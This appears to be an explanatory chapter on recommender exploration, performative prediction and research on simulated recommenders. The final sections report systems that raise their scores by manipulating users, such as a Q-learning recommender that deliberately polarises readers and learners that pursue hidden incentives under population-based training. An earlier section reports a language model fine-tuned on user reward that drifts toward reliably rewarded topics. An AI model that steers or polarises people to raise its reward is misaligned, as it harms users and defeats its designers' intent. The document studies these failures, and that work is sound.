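In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the value of exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. The platform normally recommended videos it predicted people would like, with no deliberate exploration. With this kind of recommender, a small share of videos gets most of the attention and users rarely see the rest.

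Companies have found it difficult to justify exploration because it often appears useless or harmful in ordinary A/B tests. Users who get uncertain videos may watch less right away, while the benefits take time to appear and also reach the control group. Once users in the exploring group have discovered a good video, the platform can recommend it to the control group, and both groups get recommendations from models trained on the same pooled data. In addition, if only 5% of users explore the whole collection in a small test, each video gets about a twentieth of the exposure it would get in a full launch, so few videos find an audience.

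Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users would see only one random 5% of the videos, and a second group would see only another 5%. They often kept all of a creator's videos together. The platform filled every slot as usual for one group of users, but for the other it reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive responses. A video lost access to the reserved slots once it passed a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only its results after that.

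| Positive responses after leaving the reserved slots | Increase in the number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|
| More than 100 in a week | 119% |
| More than 1,000 in a week | 59% |
| More than 10,000 in three months | 48% |
| More than 1 million in three months | 51% |
| More than 10 million in three months | 54% |

The increase stayed at about 50% even for the biggest hits. It should have shrunk at the higher levels if exploration had only given mediocre videos a brief boost. The difference in early successes also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group later made more videos that found an audience.

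To test whether users benefit from having more videos to discover, Su and colleagues hid a random share of the collection from some users for four weeks. The number of people who had a satisfying visit each day fell, as judged by a model that predicts answers to satisfaction surveys. The drop grew over time and was roughly proportional to the loss of discoverable videos. This is indirect evidence, since people might miss what they lose more than they would value an equal addition. Su and colleagues caution that the benefit may level off as the collection grows.

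Another experiment tested the value of the data more directly. The researchers trained one model on data from an exploring group and another on data from a non-exploring group, then used both to serve users without exploration. The model trained on the exploring group's data made less uncertain predictions and left users more satisfied, by a margin that kept growing over three months. This is strong evidence that showing people uncertain items can improve the advice that others get later.

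### The neural linear bandit

For regular use, Su and colleagues built exploration into the platform's ranking with a *neural linear bandit*, a form of Thompson sampling. The platform already had a neural network that predicted whether a given user would finish a given video. The bandit uses the 128 numbers in the network's last internal layer as a description **φ** of that user and video together. The uncertainty of the prediction is σ²**φ**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**φ**, where **Σ** accumulates the descriptions in the training data much as **A** does in LinUCB, and σ² sets the overall amount of exploration. For each video, the system draws a random score centred on the network's prediction, with a spread that depends on the uncertainty, and then ranks the videos by these scores. A new video has a wide spread, so it sometimes gets a high score and appears near the top.

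The system inverts **Σ** once per training run because doing so after every view would take too much computation. The researchers chose σ² by comparing the results with the disagreement among five separately trained models, another measure of uncertainty that takes more computation.

In a six-week test, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of users who had a satisfying visit each day also rose. When the researchers split the videos as well, about 5% more videos reached 100 or 1,000 positive responses in a week, a far smaller effect than the reserved slots had.

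The gains for users appeared in an ordinary A/B test within weeks, although exploration is expected to make recommendations worse at first. Su and colleagues suggest that people on this service like new videos and were discovering new interests. If so, some of the gain would have occurred even if the platform had learned nothing from the data.

### Widening a user's interests

Researchers at Google use "exploration" for two things, which Su and colleagues call *item exploration*, giving new or little-seen videos a chance, and *user exploration*, introducing people to subjects that are new to them. A platform that shows a football fan a clip from an unknown football channel does so mainly to learn about the clip. Showing the same fan a famous baking video is meant to widen the fan's interests, since the video is already known to be good. The platform may also learn something about the fan,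 but the recommendation could be worthwhile even if it didn't.

Much of Google's recent work on user exploration relies on language models. Systems trained on past viewing tend to suggest more of the same, while a language model can use general knowledge to predict what else a person might enjoy. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) introduced a method in which a language model names a new interest and a conventional recommender finds matching videos. Running a language model at every request would be too slow and expensive for a large platform.

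Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, describe a version that Google has put into regular use. The model receives two of a user's interests and predicts a new one, and the platform computes the predictions for the possible pairs in advance. Some predictions had no logical connection to the user's interests, so the team tried training the model with a reward for good user reactions. Within 5,000 training steps, the share of predictions in the correct format fell from over 99% to 2%. The model also kept predicting subjects that usually get a good reaction, such as cats, toys and the pop group BTS.

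The team then divided the work between two models. One proposes five times as many interests as the platform needs. The other picks the best of them and is trained on how users reacted to earlier proposals. The combined system recommended a larger share of unfamiliar topics than any of the older production models in the comparison, and people responded better to its videos than to those from models designed only to exploit known tastes. The system is meant to widen people's interests, but it also generates data, because every like or skip can help train the second model. Active users explored more new interests than others, possibly because they supply more training data.

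*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports that a similar system, whose language model can process more than text, made recommendations more novel and varied and raised satisfaction in live tests.

In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write a profile of each user, listing the person's existing interests and three new but related ones for each. At every request, the system picks one existing and one new interest at random and finds videos for both. In a live test lasting more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, the number of active users by 0.03%, and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. These effects are statistically significant but very small, though they add up across billions of users.

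Videos from the new interests appeared 41% less often than videos from the existing ones, because a later ranking stage favoured familiar topics. When they did appear, people were 13.6% more likely to watch them. Wang, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking stage ranks new topics too low. But it may have let through only the most promising of the new videos, in which case showing more of them would lower the watch rate.

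Both systems choose topics that are related but new, without calculating how much the platform would learn from the user's reaction. Accepting the suggestions may change a person's tastes, and a recommender might gain by shifting those tastes toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. Researchers have studied this risk in simulations.

### When deliberate exploration is unnecessary

A *greedy* recommender, which always shows each user the item it predicts they will like most, can still learn from the variety among its users. Suppose a site can show each reader either a sports story or a story that is worth zero to everyone. The sports story's appeal is proportional to the reader's interest in sport, which runs from −1 for people who hate it to 1 for fans. If the site predicts that interest in sport makes people like the story, it shows the story to fans. If it wrongly predicts the opposite, it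 shows the story to people who hate sport and corrects the mistake from their reactions. Either way, some readers see the story without the site exploring on purpose.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a condition, *covariate diversity*, under which a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best, can learn without deliberate exploration. Whatever the current estimates are, each option must look best to some group of people, and that group must be varied enough to reveal how every relevant characteristic affects the outcome. Formally, if **X** describes a random person, the average of **XX**ᵀ, counting only people for whom **X**ᵀ**u** is at least zero, must have eigenvalues above some fixed positive number for every vector **u**. With two options, and outcomes that depend roughly linearly on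 people's characteristics, the greedy algorithm then learns about as fast as any algorithm can. If the condition fails, or there are more than two options, it may still succeed, but it can also get permanently stuck on a worse option.

The condition fails easily, for example when the sports story also has a baseline appeal that is the same for all readers. If the first few readers happen not to click, the story may look bad for everybody, and a greedy site will never show it again. Yahoo's version of LinUCB had such a baseline (the sixth number, which was always 1), so the guarantee wouldn't have covered a greedy version of it.

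Raghavan and colleagues have a similar result for any number of options, under different conditions. All the options must share a single set of weights, so a reaction to one is informative about the others. The options' descriptions must also include some random variation, and new data must arrive in batches. Under these conditions, the harm that a majority's data can do to a minority also essentially disappears.

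In practice, greedy algorithms often do well. Bastani and colleagues cite a later study in which a greedy algorithm outperformed a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. New videos are a harder case. A new video may look unpromising to everyone and have qualities that its title and topic don't reveal, so reactions to other videos help little. Google's results suggest that variety among users wasn't enough to replace deliberate exploration on its platform. Billions of people were already using a recommender without deliberate exploration, and adding some still uncovered many more popular videos and produced better training data.

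An operator that can't tell in advance whether it needs to explore could use Bastani and colleagues' *Greedy-First* algorithm. It starts without exploring and uses a statistical test to check whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they aren't, it switches to a standard bandit algorithm. A failed test also gives the operator a specific reason to explore, which is that some option hasn't yet reached a varied enough group of people. The operator can then decide whether to test that option on more people or drop it.

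### Who bears the cost

The downside of exploration for an individual viewer is usually a dull headline or a video to swipe past. Yahoo's random stories got 37% fewer clicks than stories chosen by plain ε-greedy would have got from readers outside its exploring group. Yahoo spread the random stories among readers by making a new random selection for the test at every page view, so someone who refreshed the page would often leave the test.

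Google's measurements were more demanding because the same people stayed in the same group. Users in the split experiments could see only a small part of the collection. This probably made the service worse for both groups, since Su and colleagues found that hiding videos lowers satisfaction. In the experiment that hid videos, each arm had 5% of the platform's traffic. If that means about 5% of its users, roughly 100 million people or more had part of the collection hidden from them.

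Creators have more at stake than viewers because their income may depend on their audience. In the three-month results, creators without access to the reserved slots had about a third fewer videos pass 10,000 positive responses than creators with access did. They were no worse off than before the experiment, but they missed a benefit that other creators received by chance.

The burden of exploration can also fall on very few people. In an example constructed by Raghavan and colleagues, every driver has to cross one of two bridges. Nineteen drivers in 20 can use only the top bridge, and most of the rest can use only the bottom one. One driver in 400 can use either. An algorithm that learns from all the drivers soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends those with a choice over the bottom one to get more data. If the top bridge is faster, they are the only drivers slowed down by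 the exploration. Something similar could happen on a video platform to the few people who might be interested in an obscure subject, because the platform has nobody else to test videos about it on.

The neural linear bandit's uncertainty was higher for new and unpopular videos but had almost no correlation with how active a user was, so light users shouldn't get a larger share of uncertain videos than heavy users. Su and colleagues didn't report how the exploration was distributed across languages, ages or interests.

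Bird and colleagues' three principles of autonomy, low risk and fair distribution are harder to apply here than to a conventional experiment. A reviewer can inspect both versions in an A/B test, which has an end date, whereas a bandit chooses a new trial at each visit and may never stop. Bird and colleagues argued that such systems pose risks of their own, which had received too little attention even though companies were trying these systems out on a massive scale. They added that some common safeguards may not work on them. Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), the page for the project behind their paper, noted that even scientists had barely debated how these experiments are designed.

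Autonomy gets the least protection of the three principles on these services. A viewer can swipe past any video, but can't tell which ones the platform chose partly to learn from, or ask for fewer of them. Labelling those videos would help viewers but could distort the data, because people might treat a labelled video differently. A setting that turns exploration off would avoid that problem, but the people who used it would be missing from the data. Fairness is easier to check. To reweight its logs, a service must record each item's chance of appearing, so it could also add up how much exploration each user has received and set a limit.

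## Search rankings and predictions that change what people do

People click the first search result most often, perhaps because it is the most useful or perhaps because it comes first. Ordinary click records can't separate these explanations, because the search engine always puts its highest-ranked result at the top. To find out, someone has to change the order and see what people click.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, rearranged search results without help from the search engines. They wrote a Chrome extension that hid each page of Google or Bing results as it loaded, picked an arrangement at random, and showed the page, all within about 40 milliseconds. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, and others hid the ads or shopping boxes. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of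 each click, but not the search terms or the sites visited.

The 85 participants used the extension for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers excluded each person's first four days, when they might still be thinking about the study, and clicks on pages that the extension couldn't read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Share of its clicks that the result loses |
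|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% |
| First result moves down two places | about 63% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Ads and shopping boxes appear, first result keeps its rank | 44% |
| Ads and shopping boxes appear, first result moves down one place | 66% |

In the first row, the result's share of all clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The last two rows cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

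In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, since the result it ranked first got more clicks at the top than the others did when they were moved there. But a search engine that ranked these results by clicks and never experimented could start with any of these orders and get clicks that seemed to confirm it. This mistake is harder to notice than Waze's missing morning speeds because the search engine has plenty of data, all of it consistent with the ranking.

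The researchers recruited people they trusted, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, and the Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places. The participants had consented and knew the study's purpose, and in an early test nobody seemed to notice the changes. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of a Commission investigation, had to stop after a week because the changes harmed the quality of users' results too much.

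### Performative power

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the experiment to measure *performative power*, which is how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Formally, it is the largest average change that any of the platform's available actions would cause:

P = max over actions *f* of the average over people *u* of E[dist(z(*u*), z_*f*(*u*))]

Here z(*u*) is what person *u* does now, z_*f*(*u*) is what they would do if the platform took action *f*, and dist measures the difference. Moving the first search result down two places changes how often people click it by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over those clicks is at least that large.

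The measure was designed with competition cases in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its results while giving its own service a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a hypothetical rival that gets 80% of its visits through Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If demotion and Google's boxes reduce those clicks by about 53%, Google can redirect roughly 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or 30%, of all the rival's visits.

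Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, show that performative power also limits how much a platform can gain by steering people. A platform with no such power can only adapt to what people already do. In a simple model from the survey, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase it, and two competitors with interchangeable services are enough to reduce it to zero.

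### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A ranking is partly a forecast of what people will want, and it affects what they choose. *Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a bank predicts that a borrower may default, charges more interest, and so makes default more likely. Others are self-defeating. For example, if a trip takes 60 minutes minus whatever time a navigation app forecasts, a forecast of 20 minutes attracts enough drivers to make the trip take 40. If the app forecasts 40 the next day, drivers stay away and the trip takes 20. An app that always repeats the last measured time will alternate between the two forever, although a forecast of 30 would be correct every day. Economists proved in the 1950s that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast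 changes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They describe a model by its settings, θ, and introduce a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using the model with those settings. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

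The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on a data point z. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. An operator who retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same example can describe a simplified bank. The bank has two groups of customers, riskier ones with x = +1 and safer ones with x = −1. It forecasts that a customer will default with probability 1/2 + θx, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. The true probability is 1/2 + 0.1x + 0.25θx. The 0.1x term is the difference between the groups that would exist without the forecast, and the 0.25θx term is the effect of the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast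 and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise.

A bank that ignored the effect of its forecasts would choose θ = 0.1. Once it used that model, the data would show a slightly larger difference between the groups, so it would retrain. Each retraining sets θ to 0.1 plus a quarter of its previous value, which gives 0.125, then 0.131, and eventually the stable model at 0.133. But the performative risk, 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.5θ², is lowest at θ = 0.2.

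| Model | Forecast for riskier customers | True probability | Loss from chance | Loss from bias | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback (θ = 0.1) | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| Stable (θ = 0.133) | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.2) | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the riskier customers' chance of default by five percentage points. It still has the lowest loss because its forecasts push both groups' default rates further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. If the bank forecast 50% for everyone, 60% of the riskier group and 40% of the safer group would default. Under the optimal model, those rates are 65% and 35%. The loss measures only forecasting errors, so the extra defaults among riskier customers don't count against the model.

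A reward for accuracy can therefore steer people towards predictable behaviour. In the earlier example with options A and B, the same reward led the adviser to recommend A, whose outcome was already certain. Here the adviser can also gain by making an uncertain outcome more certain. Researchers have used simulated recommenders to study whether a trained system would act on this incentive.

### Learning and steering

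Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the present data better, and *steering* means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to fit. The bank's optimal model has a loss of 0.2367 on data collected under the stable model, worse than the stable model's 0.2322. It performs better only when the bank uses it and customers respond.

A team would therefore keep the stable model if it compared the two on last month's records, but would pick the one that steers if it ran a live A/B test, with each model setting interest rates for its own group of customers. The gain in this example is only about 1%, but a test with enough customers would detect it.

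Retraining finds a stable model only if people don't respond too strongly, which means ε < γ/β. The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. γ is how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. In the road example, ε = 1, which is exactly at the limit, and the forecasts never settle.

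Even when retraining settles, it may settle on the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example that could describe a site deciding how strongly to promote a subject. The strength θ runs from −1 to 1, users' interest settles at 0.75θ, and the site's score is θ times the interest, minus θ²/2. At full strength, the site gets the highest possible score, 0.25. But it treats the interest it sees, 0.75, as fixed and calculates that lowering θ to 0.75 would improve the score. Interest then falls to about 0.56, so the site cuts back again. As this repeats, θ and the score both approach zero, the lowest possible score.

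Accurate forecasts don't guarantee a good result either. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they cause, even if people respond abruptly. In many cases, finding them is about as easy as ordinary forecasting. But he showed that these forecasts may explain none of the differences between people. Suppose an outcome has a 50% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and is certain to happen if the forecast is 90%. The 50% forecast is exactly right on average but has an average squared error of 0.25, while the 90% forecast is ten percentage points too low but has an average squared error of only 0.01.

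### Trying models on people

When the bank uses the stable model, its forecasts match its results exactly, so its records give it no reason to think another model would do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

Predictions that change what people do can have much worse consequences than a slightly higher loss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the model. To check such predictions, a hospital would need to see what happens to similar patients who continue treatment.

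An operator that assumes people respond in a simple pattern may need to try only a few models. Miller and colleagues propose a method that first estimates how people respond and then calculates the best model from that estimate. If the bank knew that default rates rise in a straight line with θ, data from two models would be enough to work out that 0.2 is best.

However, the two models must differ enough to produce visibly different results. Between θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.133, the riskier group's default rate rises by less than one percentage point. By a standard calculation, the bank would need about 27,000 customers under each model for that difference to be twice its standard error. Between θ = 0 and θ = 0.4, the rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the bank would need only about 180 customers under each. But setting θ to 0.4 does more harm per customer, because the bank tells riskier customers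 that they have a 90% chance of default and charges them accordingly. Among 180 of them, this causes about 18 defaults that wouldn't have happened at θ = 0.

Bandit methods can reduce the number of trials. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out that the bank learns more from a trial than a gambler learns from pulling a lever, because it sees the outcomes behind its loss and the gambler sees only a payout. The bank can use those outcomes to calculate what any other model would have scored on them, leaving it uncertain only about how differently people would have behaved under that model.

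If the bank knows an upper limit on people's sensitivity, it can also limit that uncertainty. In the example, another model's true loss can differ from the calculated one by at most 0.25 times the difference in θ. Suppose the bank has tried only θ = 0.133. For θ = 0.5, which forecasts certain default for one group and none for the other, the calculated loss is 0.367. The true loss must be at least 0.275, worse than the 0.232 the bank already has. The bank can reject that model without trying it on anyone, and the same reasoning rules out every θ above about 0.38. For θ = 0.2, the true loss could be anywhere from 0.220 to 0.253, so the bank still has to try it or a model close to it.

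Jagadeesan and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. It spreads a grid over the models that might still be best, tries models on the grid in random order, and removes any model that the results rule out. It then repeats this with a finer grid. The algorithm sometimes uses a model already known not to be the best, because the resulting data will help judge nearby models. The people who get forecasts from such a model are taking part in pure exploration.

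They proved that the total excess loss over T trials grows no faster than roughly

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where L is how quickly the loss changes with the data, and d measures how many dimensions the good models are spread over. If forecasts don't affect people, ε is zero and only the first term remains, which comes from ordinary sampling error. Otherwise the second term can make learning very slow. To halve its contribution to the average excess loss, an operator needs 8 times as many trials if d is 1 and about 4,000 times as many if d is 10. For a service that updates its model once a week, the second figure is useless as a practical guarantee, though real problems may be easier than the worst case.

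Theorists have made much less progress on finding optimal models than on finding stable ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that an operator can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces. To confirm that a model is optimal, the operator has to compare it with every alternative, each judged on the data it would produce. An operator who already knew how people respond could simulate these comparisons instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing methods that restrict exploration to avoid harm, but they list this as future work.

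### A warning system in Wisconsin schools

All this matters only if forecasts change what people do, and some barely seem to. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran a system from 2012 to 2023 that gave schools a dropout risk score for every middle-school student. Staff were supposed to give extra help to students labeled high-risk, so that more of them would graduate and the forecasts would turn out wrong.

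The system let researchers measure the effect of its forecasts without running an experiment on students. It turned each continuous score into a label of low, moderate or high risk at fixed cutoffs. Students just above and just below a cutoff were almost identical, but had different labels. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared these students' graduation rates in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using a method called *regression discontinuity*.

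Among 1,888 students close to the upper cutoff, those labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. Five points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect or quite a large one. The comparison doesn't measure the label's effect on students far from the cutoff, who may have needed the most help.

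A small effect would be plausible, though. The state recommended that schools prioritise high-risk students but didn't require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools got no firm instructions on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. In an earlier randomised trial, about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. A search ranking can affect a click within seconds, whereas a forecast can affect graduation only if it reaches a counsellor who acts on it, at a school that has useful help to offer.

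The Wisconsin scores ranked students well. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and less than 70% of the high-risk group. But Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts, since five schools accounted for a tenth of all dropouts. If the labels had little effect, the stable and optimal models would be almost the same. Rewarding the system for accuracy would then give it almost no reason to steer students, and the state would not need to try different models on them.

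If the warnings had worked well, rewarding accuracy could have weakened them. Suppose the bank's formula describes dropping out instead of default, and a higher forecast *lowers* the risk because it brings help, so 0.25 becomes −0.25. Retraining settles at θ = 0.08, where the model correctly forecasts a 58% risk for the riskier group. The most accurate model has θ = 0.067. It forecasts 56.7% when the true risk is 58.3%, because a stronger warning would bring more help and move the outcome closer to an even chance, which is harder to predict. Perdomo notes that designers can choose a loss that rewards a desired outcome instead of accuracy. But rewarding a model for graduations would favor forecasts that exaggerate students' risk whenever a more alarming forecast got them more help.

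## Simulated recommenders that change their users to score better

Like the bank in the earlier example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can score higher by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied which training methods lead a system to do this. They use *auto-induced distribution shift* to mean a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by prompting drivers to brake.

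Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method would lead a system to adopt that behaviour more often than chance, given enough data and capacity. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data. A recommender might gain by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, yet never learn to do so because it is trained on each click separately. Developers may not know what keeps an incentive hidden, so they may reveal it by accident when they change the training method.

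### A wrong prediction that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to see when this happens. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, and the score is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round.

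Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its average error to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the second from the next round on, so the total falls to about 1.25. The wrong prediction always increases the error in the current round and reduces it in the next.

An ordinary learner, which adjusts its predictions after each round to reduce that round's error, passed the test by staying near 0. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and can also vary settings such as how fast they learn. In large populations, the learners often made the wrong prediction, even though the scoring rule had not changed.

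### Restoring a long-term motive

The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the learner half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learner to give future rounds no weight, so it should defect every time. Cooperating counts as failure here because the learner is giving up reward now for reward later.

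Ordinary learners almost never cooperated, but learners under population-based training often did, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Each learner's own training still favoured defecting, but selection compared learners on their reward in the last round of an interval. By then, a steady cooperator was getting 0 and a steady defector −0.5, so selection replaced defectors with copies of cooperators.

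Selection had this effect even when it took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues imagine five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. The defector gets 0.5 while the others get 0, so selection copies it over one of them. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, but the original gets −0.5 because it also defected in the previous round. One round later both defectors get −0.5, and cooperators start to replace them.

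Methods other than population-based training can restore the motive. The researchers also tried an outer loop that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over a set interval. This produced cooperation too, but only when the interval was longer than one round.

*Q-learning*, which has no outer loop, also failed in some runs. It keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Such a learner mostly repeats its last action, so most of the rewards it receives are for cooperating after cooperating (0) or defecting after defecting (−0.5). This can make cooperation look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. But the researchers had to arrange this by starting it with a memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned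 to defect.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round. If a learner gives up reward in one round, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the learner that gave it up. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in both unit tests, and no Q-learning run with it settled on cooperation. The worst exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

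It didn't work in the researchers' simulated news site, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender saw each reader's type, predicted which article they would click, and put one at the top of the page. Seeing any article there increased readers' interest in that kind of article. That type of reader also became more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the top article appealed to them. The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without a selection step that copied the most accurate ones every ten visits.

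With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and their interests drifted further. Because a more accurate recommender might cause more change anyway, simply by showing people articles they like, the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection had changed their readers more at accuracies above 60%, but less below that. Within a few hundred visits, a single type of reader usually dominated the site.

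Context swapping failed here because the copies of the site drifted apart. When a recommender moved to another copy, the readers there had different interests, so what it had learned was less useful. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and with selection it barely affected the drift. Real groups of users also diverge, which makes this failure more relevant to companies than the success in the unit tests.

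Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the site. They found that selection can increase the shift without any change to what the recommender is scored on, but only when the site began with a fairly even mix of readers and the mix changed faster than individual interests did.

### Polarising readers to win later clicks

Some recommenders are designed to pursue long-term engagement, which exposes them to any incentive to change their users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied whether such a system would manipulate its users' opinions, which they call *user tampering*. They consider tampering *learnable* if changing users' preferences would increase the system's long-term reward. A system *exploits* tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations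 had no effect on preferences.

The simulated readers each receive 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader initially clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article makes this reader more likely to click left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. This is a simplified model of polarisation, which research suggests exposure to opposing views can cause.

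A Q-learning system, this time with weight on future clicks, learned a strategy with three phases. It first showed left-wing readers mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and their reactions revealed what kind of reader they were. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. For the second half of the session, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing readers got the reverse, while centrists, whom the system couldn't polarise, got what they liked. The strategy also generalised to readers outside the training group.

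Showing a strongly left-wing reader eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses the recommender about 2.4 clicks. If those eight articles raise the reader's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the recommender gains about 5.25 clicks over the last 15 articles, more than making up for the loss.

The opening phase is exploration, because the system uses readers' reactions to decide what to do next. An observer who saw only those first few articles couldn't tell whether the system was learning what readers like or how to polarise them.

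However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then kept to the source that had received the most clicks. The Q-learning system therefore hardly needed to tamper with users to score well, yet it learned to do so every time they retrained it.

### Penalising changes in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed checking for such effects before release. An operator would train a model on past records to infer people's preferences from their choices, then use it to simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

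The operator also needs a standard for judging the changes. Carroll and colleagues used both the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for how tastes change naturally. The penalised recommender gets credit for items that users value under their current preferences and for items they would have valued under each of these standards.

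The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
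| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one narrow region. The items users ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-term recommender also shifted tastes in the same direction, though less, so optimising only for the short term can still change users' tastes.

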